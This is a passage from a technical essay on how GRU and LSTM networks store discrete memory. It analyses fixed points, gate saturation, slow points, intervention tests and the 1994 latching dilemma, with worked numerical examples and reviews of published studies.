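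The reset gate, unlike the update gate, can create fixed points. With u = 2 and a reset-gate logit of 6h − 2, r is only 0.12 at the origin, so r·u is far below 1 and the empty state is stable. A large positive state opens the reset gate and sustains itself, which gives the unit a second stable state at about 0.95. The boundary between the two is at 0.35. The unit can therefore store a bit as "empty" or "full", even though it fails the simple test r·u > 1 at the origin.

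### The leak with and without feedback

Comparing two units that both have a constant update gate logit of 8 and start at +0.995 shows what feedback adds. One has no feedback, like the hand-built latch, and the other has feedback with w = 2.

| Steps of silence | State with w = 0 | State with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.711 | 0.986 |
| 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.960 |
| 100,000 | 0.000 | 0.958 |

In both units, the state moves toward the candidate at the same slow rate. Without feedback the candidate is 0, so this movement erases the bit, whereas feedback keeps the candidate close to the stored value.

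The feedback also repairs errors, although the gate slows the repair. If a disturbance lowers the second unit from 0.96 to 0.5, the state needs more than 8,000 steps to climb back above 0.9, whereas it would need two with z near 0. A designer who wants quick recovery therefore has to accept a gate that lets more in.

### Why the gate has to let go during a write

A gate that only changes speed might seem irrelevant to whether a bit flips. For a brief input it decides the matter.

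When the unit with w = 2 holds −0.96, a one-step pulse of 3 inside the tanh, more than five times the threshold, raises the candidate to 0.795. But with z = 0.9997, the state rises by only 0.0006. When the pulse ends, −0.96 is a stable state again and the feedback cancels the change. The pulse would have to last about 2,060 steps to move the state past zero.

If the gate drops to 0.0067 during the pulse, the state goes to 0.78 in one step. It is now on the positive side, and the feedback completes the write. Even an infinitely strong pulse can raise the candidate only to 1, so a one-step flip requires

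```
z · 0.96 < 1 − z
```

or z below about 0.51. The gate sets how long an input above the threshold of 0.53 has to last before the bit flips.

As shown earlier, with a single signed pulse line the average gate logit during the two flips equals the average at rest. For pulses of both signs to flip this unit in one step, both flip logits must be below about 0.04, so at least one of the two resting logits must be too. The unit then holds at least one of its values with z no higher than 0.51. Without feedback, a gate that low would lose half the value in a step or two, so the feedback must be keeping the bit.

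Irrelevant inputs pose a separate problem. Jordan and colleagues set the input to zero and treat inputs as perturbations of the resulting system, which works for a latch with long stretches without input but less well when distractors arrive at every step. Suppose the candidate is tanh(2h + 3v), where v is +1 or −1 at random, and z = 0.9997. The unit moves so slowly that it responds to the average candidate. At h = 0.96 the candidate is either about 1.0 or about −0.795, and averages only 0.10. The distractors outweigh the feedback, so the stored value fades toward zero much as it would without any feedback. The unit has two stable average states only if the weight on v is below about 0.97.

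In a GRU, the reset gate scales only the old state, so no gate lies on the path from the input to the candidate. Fixed points can therefore keep a bit through a stream of inputs only if the storing unit's input weights are small or other units filter the stream first.

### Two units

Two independent bistable units have nine fixed points, four of which are stable, one for each combination of signs. Jordan and colleagues compare this to a four-state finite state machine, in which inputs push the network from one state to another. Three independent bistable units would likewise have eight stable fixed points, one for each state of the three-bit flip-flop task.

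A two-unit GRU can have as many as five stable fixed points when its reset gates depend on both states. Jordan and colleagues found at most eleven fixed points in total: five stable, one that repels in every direction, and five saddles, which attract along one direction and repel along another. Their catalogue lists 36 arrangements with more than one fixed point.

They found the cases by hand, working out how the curves on which each unit's state stops changing can intersect, and did not prove that the catalogue is complete. The earlier version of the paper calls five states a strict upper bound on this kind of storage, while the published version calls it a possible upper bound. By contrast, it follows directly from the equation that the update gate does not move the fixed points, for any number of units.

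Two units can also produce a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts nearby states and around which the state keeps moving. Jordan and colleagues obtain one by setting U to 3 times the rotation matrix for an angle α, with the reset gates at 0.5. At α = π/3, the state spirals into the origin. When α falls below about π/3.8, the origin becomes unstable and a limit cycle surrounds it. As α decreases further, the cycle slows down, and eventually four saddle-node bifurcations replace it with four stable states.

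A network with a limit cycle can do well on a memory task if the sequences are short. In the earlier version, Jordan and colleagues trained two-unit GRUs on a ten-step form of the two-class task of Bengio, Simard and Frasconi. The first three inputs were all +1 or all −1, and the other seven were noise. With noise of variance 1, the trained network had two stable fixed points separated by a saddle, and its test loss was 0. With variance 2.5, the network had a limit cycle instead, and its test loss was 0.004. The network with the cycle can be expected to fail on longer sequences, because its answer depends on where the state is on the loop when the sequence ends. These are single examples from one set of starting weights, so they show that both solutions occur but not how common each one is.

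Another experiment tested whether a GRU can form a ring attractor, a circle of fixed points that stores a continuous angle rather than a bit. Jordan and colleagues trained a two-unit GRU for 4,000 epochs on 667 trajectories of a system with such a ring. The GRU had to predict the next 29 steps from the first observation. It failed to form the ring from several sets of starting weights and learned a finite set of fixed points instead. The same procedure succeeded on a limit cycle, and it approximated a line of fixed points with a short stretch of very slow movement.

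The failure fits the idea that small GRUs are naturally discrete memories, but a failure in training does not prove impossibility. Networks approximated the ring better as their size increased from 4 to 8 to 16 units. In practice, a chain of many fixed points and slow points may be hard to distinguish from a true continuum.

### Where the gate does more than set the speed

Jordan and colleagues argue that, because 1 − z is always positive, removing this factor preserves the whole topology of the dynamics, not just the fixed points, and they ignore the gate in most of their analysis. This is correct for one unit, because its state moves along a line, where the direction of movement at each state determines everything except the speed.

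With several units, each one has its own gate, and unequal gates can change the direction of movement as well as its speed. The fixed points stay where they are, but a stable one can become unstable. A small network demonstrates this:

```
U = [ 2  −2 ]
    [ 2  −1 ]
```

When both reset gates are near 1 and the candidate biases are zero, the origin is a fixed point. Near it, the state follows dh/dt = D (U − I) h, where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with the two values of 1 − z on its diagonal. In two dimensions, the origin is stable if D (U − I) has a negative trace and a positive determinant.

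| 1 − z in the two units | D (U − I) | Trace | Determinant | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | [[0.3, −0.6], [0.6, −0.6]] | −0.3 | 0.18 | stable |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | [[0.9, −1.8], [0.6, −0.6]] | 0.3 | 0.54 | unstable |

The origin is this network's only fixed point, and the state always stays in the square between −1 and 1. With unequal gates, the state has no stable fixed point to settle at, so it ends up on a limit cycle. Changing one gate bias therefore makes the network oscillate forever instead of coming to rest.

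This loophole does not threaten most stored bits. If the reset gates are constant, a fixed point h is stable under every possible setting of the update gates provided that, for each unit i,

```
(1 − h_i²) · Σ_j |U_ij| r_j < 1
```

The factor 1 − h_i² is small when the unit is close to ±1. For the single unit with w = 2, the left-hand side is 0.17. The network can store a bit safely in strongly saturated units, but it can lose the bit near weak states such as the origin, where the recurrent weights act at full strength.

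The differential equation does not always predict the stability of the actual GRU correctly. Each GRU step moves the state a fraction 1 − z of the way to the candidate, so the state follows the continuous path closely when 1 − z is small but can overshoot when it is large. In the same network with equal gates, the origin is stable under the differential equation at every value of z, but in the discrete GRU it is stable only if z is above 0.5. At z = 0.4, the state spirals outward.

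For one unit the discrepancy is easier to trace. Rehmer and Kroll (2022), in *The effect of the forget gate on bifurcation boundaries and dynamics*, studied a simplified discrete unit with a single gate and no reset gate. Near zero, each step multiplies the state by

```
(1 − z) w + z
```

This factor passes 1 at w = 1 for every gate value z, and the two stable states of a latch appear there in both discrete and continuous time. The factor passes −1 at w = −(1 + z)/(1 − z), and below that weight the state alternates between two values. This oscillation requires w below −6.4 at a gate logit of 1 and below about −6,000 at a logit of 8. The differential equation for one unit has no such oscillation. A one-unit latch has a positive weight, so the discrete update and the differential equation agree on which of its states are stable at every z.

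Rehmer and Kroll also scanned two-unit networks on a grid of weights and biases between −1.6 and 1.6. About 40% of the ungated networks, but only about 12% of the gated ones, fell outside the region with a single, globally stable state. They conclude that gated units almost always have one stable state, and that this makes them easy to train. If correct, this conclusion counts against the view that stable fixed points keep the bit, which requires at least two stable states for every bit. But the gate can move only the boundaries at which oscillations begin. The boundary at which a new pair of fixed points emerges from the origin depends on U alone, for any number of units, so gating does not prevent a latch from forming.

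### Fixed points of an LSTM

The claim that the gate only sets the speed does not carry over to the LSTM. Take one cell with constant gates, no input and zero bias, with u as the weight from its output back to its candidate:

```
c(t+1) = f c(t) + i tanh( u h(t) )
h(t)   = o tanh( c(t) )
```

The cell comes to rest, as before, at i·k/(1 − f), except that the candidate k now depends on c. The forget gate appears in this formula, so it helps to decide where the fixed points are. It also helps to decide how many there are. The cell is bistable when

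```
i · o · u > 1 − f
```

If the input gate equals 1 − f and the output gate is fully open, this condition reduces to the GRU's, u > 1. In general, though, the LSTM can set its gates independently. With i = 0.01, o = 1 and u = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.001. A forget gate of 0.98 then gives the cell one stable state, at c = 0. Raising only the forget gate to 0.99966 gives it two stable states, at about ±2.96. The nearly saturated gate lets very weak feedback hold a bit, so the gate and the fixed points are not alternative explanations.

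The input gate complicates this view because it multiplies the whole candidate, so closing it to block distractors also blocks the feedback that would correct errors. When the gate is fully closed, the cell keeps its value only by copying it from one step to the next.

Jordan and colleagues note that a complete treatment of one LSTM unit is two-dimensional, but they did not extend their catalogue to this case. The unit carries both c and h from step to step, and its gates depend on h. *Reconstruction, forecasting, and stability of chaotic dynamics from partial data* (2023) therefore analyses the stability of N LSTM units with a 2N by 2N matrix. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) acknowledges that the full state is the pair but treats h as the main variable, and describes this as common practice. This shortcut is risky for a latch because, when the output gate is nearly shut, cells that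 store +1 and −1 have almost the same h and can be told apart only by c.

Counts of fixed points in trained LSTMs are scarce and come from tasks other than storing bits. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023) examined LSTM walking controllers with their sensory input set to zero. One controller had three fixed points, two of them stable. Another had seven, of which two were attractors, one was marginally stable and four were saddles. Training can evidently give an LSTM several stable states, but these networks were learning to walk and balance, so the counts do not show that the stable states store a bit.

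### Telling a fixed point from a slow point

The evidence for this view in larger networks depends on numerical searches, and a saturated gate can mislead them. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* describes a common method. The 2019 paper starts from states that the trained network visits and adjusts them to minimise

```
q = (1/N) ‖ h − F(h) ‖²
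```

where F is one step of the network with zero input and N is the number of units. A small q marks an approximate fixed point. But in a one-unit GRU latch without feedback and with a gate logit of 8, q is at most about 0.0000001 for every state from −1 to 1. Any tolerance looser than that would accept all of them as fixed points, although the only real one is 0. In a GRU there is a simple remedy: measure the distance between the state and the candidate, which leaves out the factor 1 − z.

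Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021), in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, used a different test. They collected states from a network while it processed sequences, ran the network from each state under a constant input, usually for 2,000 steps, and counted the distinct end states, treating those within 0.0001 of each other as one. Most GRUs and LSTMs had a single end state before training. On a task that required a network to recall five marked values from a noisy stream, the GRUs' loss began to fall when their number of end states began to rise. An LSTM whose count never rose did not learn to recall the first value of a long sequence.

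This is the best evidence that networks acquire several stable states as they learn to remember, but the count does not fully distinguish stable states from slow ones. Two states that differ by 1 are still more than 0.0001 apart after 2,000 steps if the time constant exceeds about 217 steps. A leaky gate can therefore pass the test without an attractor. The ambiguity is greatest for the LSTMs initialized with Tallec and Ollivier's biases, which set time constants of up to 600 steps before training. These networks also showed rising counts and falling loss.

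Their maze experiment is harder to explain by leakage alone. An agent sees at the start which way to turn at the end of a corridor, so it must keep exactly one bit. For GRU agents in a corridor of length 200, Lambrechts and colleagues waited 10,000 steps before counting end states, and the count rose with the agents' reward. A pure leak would need a time constant of nearly 1,100 steps to produce distinct end states after that wait, several times more than the corridor requires. Stable fixed points are the more natural explanation, but the evidence is a correlation, and Lambrechts and colleagues did not perturb the state to see whether it returns.

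Other results suggest that gated networks don't rely mainly on strongly attracting states. In *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023), an ungated network appeared to combine stable and marginally stable fixed points, while the GRU and other gated networks relied mostly on marginally stable ones. Near marginally stable points, feedback does little to correct some disturbances.

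## Which mechanism trained networks use

A saturated gate, stable fixed points and a continuum of slow states can all store a bit over a short hold period, so good accuracy on the training task is weak evidence for any one of them. Interfering with the network during a hold period is more informative because each mechanism should respond differently.

### Four tests on one unit

A simple example is a single GRU unit with no input, a gate logit of 8 and the candidate tanh(wh), where the effective recurrent weight w is the reset gate times u. Each of the three accounts is represented by a different value of w.

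With w = 0, the candidate is always 0, so the unit can preserve a stored value only by copying it. With w = 2, the unit has stable fixed points at ±0.96. With w = 1, the candidate is close to h when h is small (0.291 at h = 0.3, for example). Every small state is then a slow point at any gate value, and the unit can store a bit as +0.3 or −0.3. This is the simplest form of a continuum, in which feedback cancels most of the leak without pulling the state strongly toward any particular value.

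An experimenter can do four things while the unit holds its bit:

1. Extend the wait far beyond the time constant 1/(1 − z), which here is about 3,000 steps.
2. Displace the state slightly and see whether it returns, stays or drifts.
3. Force the gate to 0.5.
4. Remove the recurrent part of the candidate.

| Test | Gate alone | Stable fixed points | Continuum of slow states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long wait | both values fade to the same state | both values stay | both values drift slowly |
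| Small displacement | error stays, relative to the gap between the two values | state returns | error along the continuum stays |
| Gate at 0.5 | value halves at every step | value stays | drift speeds up, but the value outlasts many halvings |
| No recurrent part | no change | value fades over about 1/(1 − z) steps | value fades over about 1/(1 − z) steps |

For the three example units, the predictions come to the following numbers:

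| Quantity | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | ±0.995 | ±0.30 | ±0.958 |
| Size after 10,000 steps | 0.035 | 0.27 | 0.958 |
| Gap between the two values left after 10,000 steps | 3% | 91% | 100% |
| Small displacement left after 10,000 steps | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Size after 10 steps with the gate at 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.958 |
| Size 10,000 steps after removing the recurrent part | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.033 |

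During a long wait at w = 0, both stored values decay toward the same candidate, so the gap between them closes. At w = 2 each value equals its own candidate, and the gap remains. At w = 1 the candidate is slightly closer to zero than the state, so the values drift slowly toward zero. In a larger network, the drift depends on how precisely training has balanced the feedback against the leak. The drift may end at a few scattered fixed points, in which case an imperfect continuum looks like a set of attractors after a very long wait.

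The displacement test is easy to misread unless the remaining error is compared with the gap between the unit's two stored values. After 10,000 steps, a small displacement has shrunk to 3% of its original size in the unit without feedback and to 6% in the bistable unit. But in the unit without feedback, the gap has shrunk by the same factor, so the error is as large as ever relative to it. The bistable unit removes the error and keeps the gap, though it corrects less than 3% of the error in the first 100 steps. Lowering the gate to 0.5 after the displacement speeds this up, leaving less than 1% of the error after ten steps. In a network of many units, the experimenter has to try displacements in several directions, because those across a continuum can die out while those along it remain.

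Forcing the gate is the quickest way to tell which mechanism a network uses. The gate-only latch's value halves at each step, falling from 0.995 to 0.124 in three steps. The unit with w = 2 stays at ±0.96 because the gate does not move its fixed points. The unit with w = 1 drifts about 1,500 times faster than before, but its original drift was so slow that it moves only from 0.30 to 0.26 in ten steps.

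Removing the recurrent part of the candidate, which a GRU also does when its reset gate is 0, turns all three units into gate-only latches. The effect takes thousands of steps to appear because the gate still holds the old value, so an experimenter who checks after 100 steps would see a 3% loss and might wrongly dismiss the feedback. Freezing the candidate at its present value doesn't work as a substitute, because at a fixed point the candidate equals the stored value and would keep supporting the bit. The replacement has to be the same for both values of the bit.

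Forcing the forget gate in an LSTM can give a false result because this gate helps set where the fixed points are. The earlier example cell has stable states at about ±2.96. To keep them at f = 0.5, its input gate would have to rise from 0.01 to about 15, but a sigmoid cannot exceed 1. The LSTM therefore loses the bit even though feedback was stabilising it. The test can also mislead in a GRU network, since some fixed points become unstable when the gate is low.

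### How a search mistakes a slow point for a fixed point

Most evidence about trained networks comes from numerical searches for states with very low speed. Since a GRU unit's speed is the distance between state and candidate multiplied by 1 − z, a search with speed threshold ε accepts any state for which

```
| k − h | < ε / (1 − z)
```

The threshold has to be small compared with 1 − z, or it hardly restricts the distance at all. With ε = 0.01, the accepted distances are:

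| Gate z | Accepted distance between state and candidate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.9997 | 30 |

The state and candidate both lie between −1 and 1, so they are at most 2 apart, and every state passes in the last row. For a larger network, the search usually applies the threshold to the length of the whole velocity vector, which makes the test stricter. If 100 units are each at a distance of 1 from their candidates, that length is 10(1 − z), and the state passes a threshold of 0.01 once z exceeds 0.999, a logit of 6.9.

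Dividing the speed by 1 − z removes the gate's contribution, but feedback alone can also create slow points. At h = 0.3 in the unit with w = 1, the state and candidate differ by only 0.0087, below the threshold even without a gate. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, point out that separating slow points from fixed points requires mathematical analysis in addition to minimising speed.

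They did that analysis on networks without gates in which all the feedback passes through a single number, so that they could count the fixed points from an equation in one variable. The networks had to remember two real numbers and report their sum at the end of a trial of about 40 steps. Of 100 networks, 97 learned the task by forming a flat stretch of slow states. At the end of training, at least half of those 97 had only one true fixed point. Accuracy rose with the length of the flat stretch but showed no clear relation to the number of fixed points.

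Training a network to store a real number can produce a continuum of slow states without any gate. The drift only has to be slow compared with the length of the trial. Storing a bit requires less precision, so this result does not establish what a flip-flop network learns. But it shows that a group of very slow states found by a search need not contain several attractors.

### Fixed points in trained GRUs and LSTMs

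In the largest survey, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on the three-bit pulse task. They used four architectures: ungated networks, update-gate networks (GRUs without a reset gate), GRUs and LSTMs. They combined each architecture with two activation functions, three sizes from 64 to 256 units and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained each of the 96 resulting configurations from 30 random starting points.

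They searched for fixed points by numerical optimisation with the pulse inputs set to zero, and included approximate ones, where the network's state moves very slowly on the time scale of the task. In a representative network, the search found eight stable points, one for each combination of three bits, and saddles between them with one, two or three unstable directions. Three independent bistable units have the same kinds of fixed points: eight stable ones at the corners of a cube, 12 saddles on its edges, six on its faces and one point at its centre that is unstable in all three directions.

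Maheswaranathan and colleagues then started each network 100 times at a small distance from each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it reached. The resulting maps of transitions were very similar across architectures and activation functions. However, a standard measure of how well the geometry of two networks' activity lines up grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. So the networks shared the arrangement of fixed points but differed in the shape of the paths between them. The researchers left out networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common one, which removes some of the variety, but these made up less than 10% of the population.

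The saddles are better evidence against a pure gate latch than the eight stable points, some of which could be slow points. Without feedback, a unit has only one fixed point during silence, and each step shrinks any small displacement from it by the factor z, so the point has no unstable direction. A true saddle in a GRU therefore requires feedback through the candidate. The 100 restarts are also a rough displacement test, although the maps show only where the state ended up, not how quickly it got there.

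Later work narrowed the universality claim. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) presents several tasks on which networks with identical training settings found qualitatively different solutions, even though their outputs during training were the same. Jordan and colleagues had already obtained different solutions from two-unit GRUs trained at different noise levels, one with two stable fixed points and one with a limit cycle.

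The result held up for the flip-flop task itself. In *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs*, Kim, Can and Krishnamurthy trained GRUs, simpler gated networks and ungated networks on the three-bit task, and all of them used eight stable fixed points. The gated networks tended to use marginally stable points only in a second version, in which each pulse had a random real value between −1 and 1. Networks must store a real number in that version, so it isn't evidence that GRUs store bits on a continuum.

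Even for real numbers, the comparison between gated and ungated networks needs a correction. Kim, Can and Krishnamurthy accepted states with a speed below 0.01 as fixed points, measured the slowest rate at which a small displacement decays, and counted a rate close to zero as marginal stability. But a gate near 1 reduces this rate at every fixed point. In the single unit with w = 2, this rate is 0.83 per step with z = 0 and 0.0003 at a gate logit of 8, although the attractor is the same. Gated networks would therefore appear closer to marginal stability even if their feedback were as strongly attracting as that of ungated networks. The conclusion may well be right, because the task requires something close to a continuum, but the rates support it only after a correction for 1 − z.

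Very small GRUs provide more direct displacement evidence. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2025) presents a method for locating the boundary between two attractors' basins, the sets of starting states that lead to each attractor. A two-unit GRU trained on one bit had two stable fixed points and a saddle, and a three-unit GRU trained on two bits had four stable fixed points. Dabholkar and Barak started the three-unit GRU at states between pairs of fixed points and ran it forward to see which one it approached, repeatedly halving the interval that contained the boundary.

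They also displaced the three-unit GRU by the same amount in two directions. A push straight toward another stored value did not change the memory, while a push toward the nearest part of the boundary did. Stable fixed points would produce both outcomes, whereas on a continuum the state would have stayed roughly where either push left it. The evidence is good for these networks, but a three-unit network is small, and the experiment does not separate the gate's contribution from that of the feedback.

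### What fixed points achieve without gates

Recent studies of ungated networks supply part of the missing comparison, because any memory in such networks must come from feedback. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) used ordinary gradient descent to train a network whose feedback passes through a single number, and it learned the one-bit flip-flop task. They argue that the task requires bistability, which linear networks lack. This claim is reasonable for an ungated network, but a GRU has another option over short waits, since the hand-built latch passes with only one stable state at rest.

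An ungated network also has to write to memory without a gate to open. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, trained a network with two-dimensional feedback on two bits and found four attracting fixed points. When they switched on an input to the first channel, two of these points disappeared. A state at either of those two has to move to one of the remaining points, which completes the write. The same kind of bifurcation flips the single bistable neuron.

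Slow dynamics are harder to obtain this way. Dinc and colleagues also built large flip-flop networks by drawing each neuron's weights at random from a distribution modelled on trained networks. The neurons had time constants of about a millisecond. A thousand neurons were enough when the memory variable changed on a similar time scale, but a time scale of a second required roughly a million. A simple estimate gives the same order of magnitude, because slowing the dynamics a thousandfold requires feedback within about a thousandth of exact balance, and the average of a million random weights is about that precise. A gated unit gets the same slowdown from a logit of 6.9. The comparison applies only to random construction, since training could tune individual weights and need far fewer neurons.

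*From Redundancy to Minimality* compares small piecewise-linear networks with a reference grid that has a stable state for each combination of bits and a saddle at each intermediate position. In the networks that reached the minimal form, and in the larger networks they came from, every training method recovered the stable states, but even the best method recovered only about 55% of the saddles for two bits and 41% for three. The task seems to constrain the stable states more than the saddles between them.

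In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) found that networks don't even need stable fixed points to store bits. They first trained an ungated network on three bits in the usual way and obtained the cube of stable fixed points. Forty other normally trained networks had closely matching activity. They then trained a second network with a penalty for activity that could linearly predict the first network's activity, and a third with a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

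The second network had no stable fixed point at any of the eight outputs. The third had a fixed point at every corner of the cube, but none was stable. Both held the bits in oscillating activity, and their output had slight flaws. When Qian and Pehlevan lengthened the trials and raised the noise, most networks performed almost equally well, and the third did somewhat better than the normal ones at high noise. None of the three accounts describes these two networks. They appeared only under a special penalty, but they show why good performance on moderately longer waits is not enough to infer attractors.

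### How far the evidence separates the accounts

No published study appears to run all four tests on the same trained GRU or LSTM, though one may exist that uses other names for them. For long waits, the best result is still from the maze experiment by Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues, in which GRU agents kept distinct end states after 10,000 steps. The evidence on displacement comes from the small GRUs and the restarts in the 2019 survey. Studies of trained flip-flop networks do not seem to have tried forcing the gate or removing the recurrent part of the candidate, the two tests that would measure what the gate contributes.

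On the pulse task, the results so far favour stable fixed points over pure copying and over a continuum. They leave open whether a trained network would also keep its bit without the fixed points. Feedback and a saturated gate can coexist in a single unit, and each can then hide the loss of the other. For the unit with w = 2 and a gate logit of 8, which starts at 0.96, the combinations are:

| Intervention | State after 100 steps | State after 10,000 steps |
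|---|---|---|
| none | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| feedback removed | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| gate forced to 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| both | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Over 100 steps, removing either mechanism alone does almost no harm, but removing both erases the bit. An experimenter who removed only one could conclude that the other was responsible, and that conclusion would depend on which one they removed. Experiments therefore need to remove the mechanisms both separately and together, at more than one delay.

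Testing this unit only during silence also misses how the gate protects the bit from input. The opposing input of 3 takes about 2,060 steps to flip the bit at a gate logit of 8, but only two steps with the gate at 0.5. The forced-gate test should therefore include irrelevant inputs as well as silence.

Other mixtures of gate saturation and feedback give intermediate results. With w = 0.9 the unit isn't bistable, so a search for stable states would find only one, but near zero its feedback cancels nine tenths of the leak and multiplies the time constant by ten. A gate logit of 5 gives a time constant of 149 steps without the feedback and about 1,490 with it. Forcing the gate to 0.5 while keeping the feedback reduces the time constant to about 20 steps, so neither mechanism alone accounts for the memory.

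The balance between gates and feedback may also differ between tasks. Nearly all the fixed-point evidence comes from pulse inputs, where a channel is silent between writes, and feedback works best during silence. In the token version of the flip-flop task, distractors keep arriving while the network holds the memory, so a network trained on that version may depend more on its gates. The eight stable points of the pulse task are poor evidence for or against this.

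## The case that gating makes discrete memory easy to learn

A GRU or LSTM can hold a bit, but training may not find the weights for it. The claim that gates make this easy can mean three things. A gated network might learn a latch more easily than an ungated recurrent network does. It might learn one more easily than a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, which accesses all earlier inputs directly instead of carrying a state. Or the latch might be easy to learn in absolute terms, without comparison to another architecture. The evidence for each claim is different, and the argument about ungated networks is the oldest.

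### The latching dilemma of 1994

Bengio and colleagues proved that a network cannot both store a bit robustly in an attractor and send a strong error signal back to the moment when it stored the bit. Gradient descent adjusts a weight according to how a small change in it would have altered the final error. To find the effect of an early step, it needs the derivative of the final state with respect to the early one. For a single unit, this is a product with one factor per step:

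```
dh(T)/dh(0) = F′(h(T−1)) · … · F′(h(1)) · F′(h(0))
```

F is one step of the network. In a larger network, the factors are matrices. A follow-up paper, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, attributes the difficulty to their product.

The same factors determine whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks. If they are below 1 in size, the disturbance shrinks and the memory recovers, but the error signal shrinks at the same rate. For the bistable neuron tanh(2h), the factor is 0.166 at the stored states of ±0.96, so about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ of the error signal is left after ten steps.

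Keeping the state elsewhere in the same basin of attraction does not solve the problem. Between −0.44 and 0.44 the slope of tanh(2h) is above 1, so the error signal grows, but disturbances grow too and can push the state across zero. Bengio and colleagues therefore call a network robustly latched only if its state lies where the dynamics contract over every later stretch of time. They proved that sufficiently small input noise cannot dislodge such a state, and that its derivative with respect to past states goes to zero.

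A weaker latch loses less of the signal. At a recurrent weight of 1.1, each step multiplies the signal by 0.82, so about 2% of it survives 20 steps. But at this weight, a steady opposing input of only 0.02 is enough to erase the stored state.

The weight update adds up contributions from all steps, so the larger contributions from recent steps outweigh the small ones from the distant past. Training therefore improves the network's use of recent inputs, even when a change in the weights could move an early state into the correct basin.

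The experiments used one neuron, which received three trainable inputs followed by noise. For sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the initial recurrent weight was small. In a second experiment, Bengio and colleagues fixed the weight at 1.25, which made the neuron bistable from the start, so training only had to find the inputs that set its state. Success still became very rare as the sequences grew longer. At that weight, each step multiplies the signal by 0.62, so over the 17 noise steps of a 20-step sequence it would shrink to about 0.0003 of its original size.

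They tried changing the training method rather than the unit. Simulated annealing, which tries random changes without using the gradient, did well on all their problems but needed about ten times as much training as the other methods. A method that rescaled each weight's step by the local curvature beat ordinary gradient descent, but it also got worse as the time span increased.

### What a gate does to the error signal

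Differentiating the update of a single GRU unit with respect to its old state h gives three terms:

```
dh(t+1)/dh(t) = z + (1 − z) k′ + z′ (h − k)
```

Here k′ and z′ are the derivatives of the candidate and the update gate with respect to h. The first term is the direct copy, the second is the feedback through the candidate, and the third exists only if the gate depends on the state.

For a constant gate, the third term is zero. With the candidate tanh(2h), k′ at the stored state is 0.166, so the derivative is

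```
z + 0.166 (1 − z) = 1 − 0.834 (1 − z)
```

The stored states stay at ±0.96 for every value of z, but the survival of the error signal changes enormously:

| Gate | Derivative per step | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (z = 0) | 0.166 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁷⁹ |
| logit 1 | 0.776 | 0.08 | 9 × 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻¹¹⁰ |
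| logit 5 | 0.9944 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| logit 8 | 0.9997 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

At a logit of 8, about 76% of the signal survives 1,000 steps, while the unit still has both stable states. This doesn't contradict the 1994 theorem, which describes the limit as the delay grows. The derivative is still below 1, so the signal eventually vanishes, but the gate can postpone this until well after the sequence ends.

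The gate provides this signal without reducing the size of the disturbances the unit can tolerate in its candidate. In the 1994 analysis, if the slope near the undisturbed path is at most λ, the state stays within a distance d of that path as long as each disturbance is smaller than (1 − λ)d. Gating multiplies 1 − λ by 1 − z, so at a logit of 8, the largest disturbance the unit can tolerate directly in its state is about a three-thousandth of what it would be without the gate. But a disturbance that arrives through the candidate is also multiplied by 1 − z before it reaches the state, so the two factors cancel exactly.

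The best theoretical argument for gating is that a gate can change how fast a neuron takes in inputs and corrects errors, slowing both while the network waits and speeding both up when it writes. An ungated neuron must always do both at the same speed. The argument doesn't cover disturbances that bypass the candidate, such as an error added directly to the state or an irrelevant input that lowers the gate.

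The formula with a constant gate also leaves out the paths through the gates, so it describes a hold well but a write badly. In a GRU at a fixed point, h = k, so the third term, which is the path through the update gate, is zero. During a write, it can be the largest term. Suppose the unit holds −0.96, the candidate is +0.96, the gate has a recurrent weight of 4, and z is passing through 0.5. Then z′ is 1 and the third term is −1.92. The whole derivative is about −1.3, so the signal grows and changes sign. The reset gate adds another path, which is part of k′.

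For an LSTM, the direct path runs along the cell state, and the derivative is a product of forget gates:

```
dc(T)/dc(0) along the cell = f(1) · f(2) · … · f(T)
```

A forget-gate logit of 8 leaves 71.5% after 1,000 steps. The original cell, with its fixed self-connection of 1.0, would leave 100%. This product omits the route from the cell to the output h and from there to the next step's gates and candidate. Each such contribution carries the factor

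```
o(t) · ( 1 − tanh²(c(t)) )
```

so it is small if the output gate is nearly shut or the cell holds a large value. For the weak-feedback LSTM cell with stable states at ±2.96, including the candidate's feedback raises the surviving signal only from 71.5% to 72.3%. With an open output gate, a small cell value and large recurrent weights, the omitted paths could dominate.

An error signal that persists across the delay must still reach the weights through the candidate or the gate logit, and a saturated gate shrinks the gradient along both paths.

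### An explanation in terms of bifurcations

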